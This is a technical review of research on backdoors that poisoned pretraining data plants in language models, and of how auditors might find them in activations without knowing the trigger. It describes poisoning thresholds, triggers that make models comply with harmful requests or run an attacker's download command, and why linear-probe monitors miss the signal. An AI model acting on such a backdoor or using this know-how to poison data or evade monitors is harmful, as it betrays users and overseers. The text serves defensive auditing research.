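# How backdoors from poisoned pretraining data appear in a language model's activations, and whether they can be found without knowing the trigger

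## Backdoors, activations and the auditor who lacks the trigger

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen response when its input meets a particular condition, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Gaperon-8B, an open English-French model with eight billion parameters from the French research institute Inria, contains two backdoors. The model normally continues an English text in English, but it switches to French if the text ends with three particular Latin words, and to German if it ends with three others. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted both backdoors to give researchers harmless examples to study, and tested them on 1,000 web documents from outside the training data. The French trigger switched the language in 98.9% of cases. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives this trigger as "Nocturnus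 Aurorum Magnificat".

The rules entered the model through its pretraining data, the trillions of words of mostly web text from which a language model first learns to predict what comes next. Godey and colleagues scattered poisoned documents through that text, each written to teach the model to link a trigger to a response. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reproduce a few in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. One begins as an English sentence about software that can "store and analyze large volumes", breaks off for the trigger, and finishes in French. No document states a rule, but the model has to switch to French to predict the next word well after those three Latin words. The model saw each poisoned document once, and the triggers made up about one in four million of its training tokens (words or pieces of words). Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned documents per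 language, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred can be enough.

Souly and colleagues trained some models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and another to comply with harmful requests that it refuses when the trigger is absent. In some of the test models that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built for *ToxScreen*, adding "pls" to a harmful prompt makes the model comply instead of refusing. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the intended response. They also test near-miss prompts, which contain something similar to the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, to see how closely a prompt must match the trigger.

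The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces backdoor attacks to 2017, when researchers put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan", and some call a backdoored language model a "sleeper agent".

### Planted rules and accidental ones

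Models pick up unwanted associations even without an attacker. In an example from *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), 90% of the correct answers in a training set happen to include an irrelevant date, so the model may learn that a date makes an answer correct. This accidental association is called a spurious correlation. One difference with a planted backdoor is that someone chose both the trigger and the response.

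The trigger is also rare, and this matters more to an auditor than the intent does. If an image classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, testers will sooner or later see it fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. But an ordinary benchmark will not contain a trigger such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows a million billion ordered strings of three words. The backdoored model therefore scores about the same as a clean one, as the attacker intends.

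The distinction between planted triggers and natural features is not firm. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, which made hats a working trigger for the label "cat" in a dataset that still looked plausible. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else pushes a normally trained classifier towards the label "tennis ball", without any planted trigger. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested normally trained models of program code across 44 combinations of model, task and target, and found that such "natural backdoors" were common. These were weaker than planted backdoors, and inputs with natural triggers were harder to separate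 from clean inputs inside the model than inputs with planted triggers were.

How much this matters in practice depends on the trigger. A string of pseudo-Latin that changes the output language 99 times in 100 is hard to explain as an accident. But Hughes and colleagues also trained models that respond negatively whenever a prompt concerns a certain famous person, with no special wording needed, and a model could learn the same habit from ordinary web text. Every detection method has to assume something about how a planted rule appears inside the model. A common assumption is that triggered inputs produce activations that are separate from those of normal inputs, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows of this assumption can design the attack to violate it.

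### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Gaperon-8B is a typical one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives its dimensions. The model first splits text into tokens, and the three-word French trigger becomes nine of them. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. Each of its 32 layers computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position.

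Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part called the MLP. The attention heads, 32 per layer in Gaperon-8B, copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

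A position in such a model can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the complete trigger can have no effect before its last token. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French backdoor's signal does gather at that token's position, then passes through the middle layers and becomes French logits in the last layer.

A vector of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much research on model internals assumes that a piece of information lies along a direction in that space. For example, subtracting the activations for a set of English sentences from those for the same sentences in French, then averaging the differences, gives a direction from English towards French. One activation can hold many pieces of information at once, each as an amount along its own direction, and a measurement along one direction misses anything at right angles to it. An auditor who measures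 only how French an activation looks may therefore miss a trigger whose signal lies along another direction.

### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer to tell French from English. If a probe succeeds, the property can be read from the activations at that layer, but the model may or may not use it.

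Activation patching tests whether a particular activation helps cause the backdoor's output. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with the real trigger and stores its activations, then runs it again with a fake trigger and replaces one activation with the stored value. If this makes the French continuation more probable, that activation carries some of the trigger's signal. Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched to the real one in length.

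A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, with its strength on a given input, is called a feature. The dictionaries that Antoun and colleagues trained for Gaperon-8B have 32,768 or 131,072 features. Researchers can also change a feature's strength to see how the output changes. On one triggered prompt about an educator, setting a handful of features to zero changed the continuation from French to English.

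In the Gaperon studies, all of these tools relied on a known trigger. Patching needs a triggered run to copy from, and a probe for the trigger would need labelled examples of it. An SAE trains on unlabelled text, but Antoun and colleagues chose the relevant features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones. They also tried to approximate an audit without the trigger by training SAEs on text from which they had removed it, but they still scored the resulting features on triggered prompts.

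In a blind audit, the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the response it triggers. The backdoor will almost certainly stay inactive on the prompts the auditor tries, and the activations may look much like those of a clean model. The auditor can look for any trace the backdoor leaves on untriggered prompts, generate and test candidate triggers, or monitor the model in use and try to catch the attacker's prompt when it arrives.

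### Three questions an audit can answer

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Model-level detection means determining whether a suspect model contains a backdoor. This was the original aim of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results. A reliable positive result is enough to keep a model out of service, even if nobody ever identifies the trigger.

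Input-level detection tests whether a particular prompt is triggering a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, covers methods that score each input by how abnormally the model processes it. Such a detector can monitor a model in use, but it cannot establish beforehand that the model has no backdoor, because it can flag a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

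Trigger recovery finds the string itself. This is the most useful answer because anyone can check a proposed trigger by adding it to a batch of prompts and counting how often it works, but a string that passes may not be the planted one. Hughes and colleagues ran three search methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger piece by piece. These produced generic jailbreaks, strings that break down a model's refusals even without a backdoor. A much cruder method did better. It tried about 24,000 random tokens one by one, ranked them by attack success rate, and picked out the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, so their result shows that ranking works once the trigger is on the list. An auditor who lacks the trigger still has to get it onto the list, which is most of the problem.

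### What the auditor may hold

An auditor with the training data can search it for poisoned documents and may not need the model's activations. NIST notes that this works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data, which it does not in Gaperon. Most auditors will not have the data. Reese and colleagues observe that many organisations take their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of how those models were trained. Hughes and colleagues add that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned documents.

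The next best thing for an auditor to have is the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, together with a clean reference, which is a related model the auditor believes to be free of the backdoor. The auditor can run both on the same prompts and compare their activations. Hughes and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic, but that depends a good deal on when the backdoor was added. If it was added during fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a smaller dataset, the earlier model can serve as the reference, provided someone kept or published it. If it was added during pretraining, all the versions built on the pretrained model may carry it, and a clean reference would have to come from a separate and very expensive training run.

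An auditor who has only the weights can still run any prompt and read every activation. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor also knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, and can therefore score candidate triggers by their effect on it. Microsoft has built a scanner for the harder case, where the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the response, and it too needs the model files.

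The last kind of auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes methods for this auditor that don't use activations. Some vary a prompt step by step and check whether the model's prediction stays the same, and others ask the model for its reasoning and check whether it supports the answer.

An activation test needs the weights and a supply of prompts, and sometimes a clean reference, but not the training data. In weight analysis, by contrast, the auditor looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running any input. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available, but was much weaker on large ones.

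Most of the detection tests also used models that acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned roughly 800 models, most of them on data in which one example in ten was poisoned. Microsoft tested its scanner on models its researchers had backdoored by fine-tuning. The detailed evidence about circuits, however, comes from Gaperon, where the poison was a trace in trillions of tokens of pretraining data. A good score on the fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that the same test would find a backdoor like Gaperon's.

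## How a few hundred documents teach the association

Researchers used to measure a pretraining attack by the share of the data that the attacker controls. By that measure, the attack should get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text and the same share requires more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

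The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each of these eight training sets and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

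A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Because the backdoor produces gibberish, researchers can measure its effect at any point in pretraining. They could measure a backdoor for harmful compliance only after safety training, because a model that hasn't been taught to refuse will continue a harmful text if the prompt leads that way.

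The measure of collapse was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability a language model gives to the i-th token after seeing the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

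The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they learned the backdoor about as well and after about the same number of poisoned documents.

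The threshold of 100 to 250 documents applies to this response and this kind of document, and other backdoors need more. The training sets were also small by current standards. Gaperon-8B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as the largest model here.

### The language switch in Pythia

Gibberish is a crude response, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints from throughout training. With these, they could resume pretraining from the halfway point for at most a few hundred steps instead of doing a full run. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, almost regardless of how much clean text came between them.

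They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-miss prompts on which the model correctly stays in English. It remained high in the main runs. In a harsher experiment, several batches (the sets of texts a model processes before each update to its weights) contained only poison, and the model began to switch language on some near-miss prompts too. Further training on clean text soon corrected most of these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. If the poison came early in pretraining, the clean text that followed may therefore have removed the reactions to near misses that an auditor would need to find the trigger by getting gradually closer to it.

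The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when half of each batch was poison than when a tenth was. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model must have a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data to learn the rule, so extra examples within one update are partly wasted. With fully poisoned batches, four updates were enough for a strong backdoor, but at 1,024 sequences per batch those updates used about 4,000 examples. The from-scratch runs cannot test this hypothesis because their poisoned documents were spread so thinly that most fell in separate updates, which made the number of documents nearly the same as the number of updates that included poison.

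### Why clean text may fail to dilute the poison

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant because clean text rarely contains the trigger. After each batch, pretraining adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, so a poisoned document makes gibberish, or German, more probable after the trigger. A clean document would directly undo this only if it contained the trigger and continued normally, and almost none do if the trigger is rare enough. Twenty times as much clean text therefore adds almost nothing that contradicts the association. If the trigger were a common word, clean text would often contradict the association, and whether the model learned it should depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

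Souly and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. This may contribute, but it can't fully explain why dilution matters so little. Their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models each learned the backdoor about equally well with half, normal and double amounts of clean text, although the model's size stayed the same.

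Fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence for the first explanation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed. They fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so it increases very little when n rises a hundredfold. They warn that other formulas would fit the data too.

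*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs that trained a model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean examples kept the model from making hidden calls on prompts without the trigger.

The percentage of poisoned examples did matter in one attack without a rare trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday prompts, written by another model that had been instructed to love a certain target, such as Catholicism. They filtered out every answer that visibly referred to the target, but the trained models still picked up the preference. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned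 and 6,000 clean. The clean examples were neutral answers to the same general kind of prompt, so training on them could weaken the preference, whereas training on text without a trigger can't weaken a model's response to the trigger. The result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the attack differs from an ordinary backdoor in other ways too. A direct test would add clean documents in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. If the explanation is right, adding more of these documents should increase the number of poisoned documents needed.

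The explanation also has to account for forgetting. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data alone, attack success slowly fell, although none of that data was written to counter the backdoor. This is likely because the weights that store the backdoor also serve other predictions, so they drift as the model keeps learning. The rate of decay depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no general conclusion.

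### What survives later training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example conversations. They often also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. A backdoor from pretraining affects the finished assistant only if it survives this further training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this before the work on counts. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through both stages of chat training. A gibberish backdoor survived almost intact, with up to 100% of triggered prompts producing nonsense. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions, also survived. A backdoor meant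 to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. Its trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text, but the answers were no more unsafe than those of clean models.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poisoned data for the gibberish backdoor. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. Because all their models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens matters. If the number matters, the threshold is between 100,000 and a million tokens, and the 420,000 tokens in the later study's 250 documents fall in that range. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues measured success after chat training, while the later study measured it before.

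Researchers don't yet know why one backdoor survived and another didn't. One explanation is that safety training works directly against harmful compliance, because the model would otherwise comply with many harmful prompts even without a trigger, but does little to correct gibberish, because the model never produces it on ordinary prompts. A test by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained their German-switching Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This opposed the backdoor response without ever showing the trigger, and attack success fell almost to zero. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that their own models were too weak to learn coherent harmful compliance in the first place. They contrast their result with a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training.

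Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the question to agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. The response tied to the trigger was a command that downloads and runs a script chosen by the attacker. They then trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for completing command-line tasks.

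When the trigger was any file path containing the company name "Anthropic", the backdoored 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in about half of single attempts. Given 32 attempts per prompt, it produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts. On matched prompts without the rare string, at most 0.06% of attempts produced the command. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose left a much stronger backdoor than documents that imitated the agent obeying it, which suggests that a model can turn a described rule into behaviour.

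The path trigger worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, which means the model had learned a pattern rather than a particular string. An auditor then has no single trigger to recover, but has more chances of finding one that works. After pretraining, the backdoor appeared on anywhere from 1% to 85% of prompts across three otherwise identical runs of the largest model. The average rose from 30% to 92% once clean supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the agent's format, so testing only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

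These experiments used far more than a few hundred poisoned documents, since a share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents here. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full number. This was a single run, and 20 times as many documents gave a slightly lower rate of 0.8%, so the low figures are noisy. No experiment described here shows a backdoor from 250 pretraining documents surviving realistic post-training.

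Later training also has mixed effects on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut attack success by half or more, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated the backdoor. An auditor therefore can't assume that later training has removed a backdoor, whether the poison entered during pretraining or fine-tuning.

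### Gaperon and Apertus

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, so researchers could study which ones models learn and how to detect them. Two open model families now contain such backdoors.

The first is Gaperon. Its poisoned documents came from a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute and followed much the same design as those in the Pythia experiment. Godey and colleagues planted the two backdoors in models of three sizes, with the following success rates.

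| Model | Training tokens | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Gaperon-8B was trained on more clean text than the 1.5B model and still learned both backdoors better, as one would expect if dilution matters little. It learned the German backdoor even though, according to Antoun and colleagues, German made up less than 1% of the training mixture. A model evidently doesn't need much training data in a language to learn a trigger for it.

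Lasnier and colleagues chose Gaperon to study how the backdoor works inside the model because its triggers work reliably. The data and models are also public, so researchers can compare what they find inside a model with the documents that caused it. But Gaperon was trained on 25,600 poisoned documents per language, about a hundred times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The circuit evidence therefore comes from a thoroughly learned backdoor. A backdoor learned from a few hundred documents might leave a fainter or less orderly trace. The model might also memorise less of the poison, which could hinder methods that try to recover a trigger from the model's memory.

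The second family is Apertus, a set of open multilingual models from Switzerland. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a trigger, and the assistant replies in German. They included each conversation only twice, to limit side effects and to explore an unstudied scale of poisoning. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and they think the small number of examples is a plausible reason. The same number of exposures, 100, also failed in the gibberish experiment, although the response, the models and the later training all differ. Apertus is still useful for checking whether detection methods can distinguish poisoned data from a working backdoor. A search of its training data could correctly find the poison, but a test that indicated a reliable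 switch to German in the released models would probably be wrong.

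## How the trigger is read, carried and turned into output

The trigger that makes Gaperon-8B output French is nine tokens long. Kulumba and colleagues traced its effect through the model's layers, numbered 0 to 31. They found that attention heads in roughly layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger signal at the last trigger token, where it stays through the middle layers, and that the MLP in layer 31 turns it into French logits. The evidence is stronger for some of these stages than for others, and part of it depends on how the researchers disabled the trigger for comparison.

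The main experiments used 100 English prompts from the pretraining data, each run with the trigger at the end, without the trigger, and with the trigger's nine tokens at the end in random order. Because the trigger ends the prompt, the model predicts the next word from the trigger's last token, so the signal gathers at the position where the output appears.

### Scoring the switch to French

To score how strongly the model leans towards French, Kulumba and colleagues chose a set F of tokens that indicate French and a set E of tokens that indicate English. They then took the difference between the average logits of the two sets at the final trigger position:

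LD = (1/|F|) · Σ(t∈F) logit(t) − (1/|E|) · Σ(t∈E) logit(t)

This logit difference had a median of +5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.7 on the same prompts without the trigger. Logits are logarithmic, so +5.5 means a typical French token in the set is about 245 times as probable as a typical English one, while −0.7 means it is about half as probable.

Activation patching also needs a run in which the trigger doesn't work. Kulumba and colleagues usually made one by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the trigger tokens, the vectors with which those tokens enter the model. They then measured how much of the lost score each patch brought back:

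recovery = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(triggered) − LD(corrupted)]

A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that fully restores the French response scores 100%.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference in the same way, but they warn against using noise. Noise can give the model's layers inputs unlike anything in training, so that the model breaks down in ways unrelated to the question. When they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect of the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as when they swapped the key words for similar ones. Kulumba and colleagues had the same problem. In six of the ten cases they read, noise had produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags.

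They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, this time corrupting the trigger by replacing each token's embedding with that of a random common English word such as "the" or "of". The corrupted run's median logit difference was −2.4 with these neutral words, compared with −0.9 with noise.

This changes the percentages even when the model's output is the same. Suppose that a patch brings the logit difference to +3.0, a made-up value. With the medians above, the recovery is

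- with noise: (3.0 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 61%
- with neutral words: (3.0 + 2.4) / (5.5 + 2.4) = 68%

If the patch instead adds the same amount in both cases, say 3.9, the neutral-word figure drops to 49%, so a difference of several points between the two methods means little without the raw scores.

Neither corrupted run behaves quite like ordinary English text. The neutral words push the model further towards English than a prompt with no trigger does. The noise gives a score close to an ordinary prompt's, but the model often produces garbage after it. The neutral words are nine random common words in a row, which is not natural English, so using them only partly follows Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to use realistic replacements.

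### Gathering nine tokens into one position

To find out at which layers the signal reaches the final trigger position, Kulumba and colleagues copied the whole residual stream vector at that position from the triggered run into the noisy one, one layer at a time. This recovered almost nothing at layer 0. Recovery then rose in an S-shaped curve, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they copied the vectors at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, as expected, because this restores the whole trigger. The information is therefore present from layer 0 but spread across nine positions, and attention has to bring it to the final one.

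Many heads contribute to this. Patching any one of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered no more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. With the trigger tokens in random order, all 128 effects were close to zero.

A head with a score of 3% may still be important, because the score measures only what the head can restore on its own, and removing it could reduce the behaviour by far more. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that works only if it receives input from both A and B. Restoring either input alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, yet corrupting either one in an intact run stops the behaviour. Heads that assemble nine tokens into one signal may well depend on each other in this way. Corrupting the heads one at a time in a triggered run would directly measure how much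 of the behaviour is lost without each one.

The order of the tokens within each word of the trigger matters much more than the order of the words. The trigger switched the language in 98.9% of cases with its three words in the right order, and in 96% to 97% of cases in four of the five other orders. Completely reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, French tokens outweighed English ones on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. No shuffled prompt had a logit difference in the range of the triggered ones.

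Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the final position. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the words would hardly matter. The attention weights are consistent with this. A head can assemble a whole word no earlier than the word's last token, and attention from the final position, especially in layers 3 and 4, concentrates on the last four trigger tokens, which are the end of the second word and all of the third.

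Addition can't explain why the reversed trigger works less well. If the words are A, B and C, the reversed trigger, CBA, contains the neighbouring pairs CB and BA. These pairs also appear in ACB and BAC respectively, and both of those orders work about 96% of the time, so the weakness must come from the arrangement of all three words. The researchers suggest that reversal may put the assembled words at positions that don't suit the heads in later layers, but this is a guess.

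The tolerance for word order only slightly helps an auditor searching for the trigger, because six of the million billion possible three-word strings set off the backdoor instead of one. An auditor who had all nine tokens but in the wrong order would usually see no switch.

The start of the gathering is less certain than its end, because the two corruption methods give different results for it. Restoring the final position at layer 3 recovered 1% with noise and 47% with neutral words. Converting these percentages back with the formula and the median scores gives logit differences of about −0.8 and +1.3, so the different baselines explain only part of the gap. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise damages the other trigger positions so badly that the heads in layers 4 to 7 receive incoherent input and cannot build on the restored vector, while neutral words leave input that the heads can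 process.

If that is right, nearly half of the recoverable effect is already available from the final position at layer 3. The researchers conclude that the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 does not depend on the type of corruption, but the 47% figure is hard to reconcile with this because it puts the halfway point of the neutral-word curve close to layer 3. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agree to within about three percentage points.

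Lasnier and colleagues provide separate evidence that the gathering happens early. They used their fake Latin triggers for the corrupted run, which is closer to the realistic replacement Zhang and Nanda advise, and scored the first token of the continuation instead of two sets of tokens. In all three sizes of Gaperon, and for both the French and German triggers, the trigger information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, or roughly layers two to eight of a 32-layer model.

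### A signal that language probes miss

After the gathering, Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP that adds to the French score until the last layer. A signal can persist without reinforcement, because whatever is in the residual stream remains unless a later layer cancels it.

Restoring the output of a single MLP between layers 5 and 30 lowered the score by 5% to 20%. The researchers regard these negative values as an artefact of putting one restored output among corrupted activations that don't match it. This is plausible, but Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against an answer. The patching results therefore don't rule out that some of the middle MLPs push the output towards English. The later layers may also play an active part, since Lasnier and colleagues found heads with strong effects in layers 27 and 30 of the same model,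 including some that also matter for ordinary French.

Kulumba and colleagues used their linear probes for French and English to test whether the signal looks like French as it passes through the layers. On natural French text, the probes gave a high probability of French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and rose to about 1 only at the very end. Shallow non-linear classifiers also failed to detect the signal. But the switch to French depends on the vector at that position in every layer. When the researchers replaced it with its noisy counterpart at any single layer, including all those between 17 and 26, the French response disappeared.

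*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover well. In this case the causal test shows that the information is present, but it remains unclear why the probes miss it.

The probes may have output "English" in the middle layers because they were detecting the language of the text so far, not the language of the next word. The two are almost always the same in ordinary text, so training on such text doesn't teach a probe to separate them. They differ on a triggered prompt, where the next word is French but everything before it is English or Latin. A useful control would be to run the probes on an English prompt that openly asks for a French translation. If they also output "English" in the middle layers there, the backdoor's signal would be no better hidden than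 that of an ordinary switch to French.

The language found in a model's activations also depends on the probe. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different probes to the same activations in up to 12 multilingual models and found different languages. One kind of probe compares an activation with the regions where activations for each language usually lie. Another, the logit lens, converts a middle-layer activation straight into word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer, and then checks which language the words belong to. The logit lens gave English more often. A third, the tuned lens, first learns to predict the last layer's activation from an earlier one, and it tended to give the languages of the task.

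Kulumba and colleagues' probes resemble the first kind. A tuned lens might detect the coming French earlier, because it is trained to predict what the model is about to produce. Bayazit and colleagues consider this a weakness for studying how a model works internally, but it could help someone who wants early warning of a backdoor.

A monitor that searched the middle layers for French-like activations would miss this backdoor. The probes do detect French in the last layer, but by then the model has nearly produced the word, so checking the language of the output would work just as well.

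### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction between English and French, which would explain why a linear probe fails. They tried to confirm this by measuring the natural direction as the average difference between the last-token activations of 30 English sentences and those of their French counterparts.

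The average is useful only if the pairs roughly agree. The researchers checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Agreement between the pairs peaked at layer 1, then declined. It partly recovered around layers 22 to 25, but they consider the direction meaningful only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29, where the trigger's signal is hardest to see, the French direction is too unstable for the signal to be described as orthogonal to it.

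The claim of a hidden signal therefore rests on finding that the probes fail even though the output still depends on the vector the probes were applied to. Nobody has measured the angle, so orthogonality is stated in the study's abstract and conclusion more firmly than the evidence supports.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. Even a measured right angle between the signal and ordinary French would therefore show only that the two have little to do with each other at that layer, not that training had placed the signal somewhere unusual.

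The direction's instability probably comes more from the measurement than from the model. The researchers' own probes could tell natural French from English at every layer, which requires some consistent difference between the two. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, also found consistent differences between languages in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each sentence. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences lay closest to the average for their own language, even though the content was the same in all three.

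Kulumba and colleagues had only 30 pairs and looked only at the last token, where much of the activation concerns the particular word that comes next. More pairs would help a good deal. If the differences from any two pairs have a cosine similarity of just 0.1, and everything they don't share is independent noise, the average of 30 differences would have a similarity of about 0.88 to their shared direction, and the average of 300 would have a similarity of about 0.99.

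If researchers had a reliable French direction, they could measure the angle between it and the trigger's direction. A more telling experiment would be to remove the French direction from the final trigger position at a middle layer and test whether the trigger still works, then remove the trigger's direction and test whether the model can still write French. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether the two directions can be separated in this way.

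### The last MLP and the puzzle of layer 17

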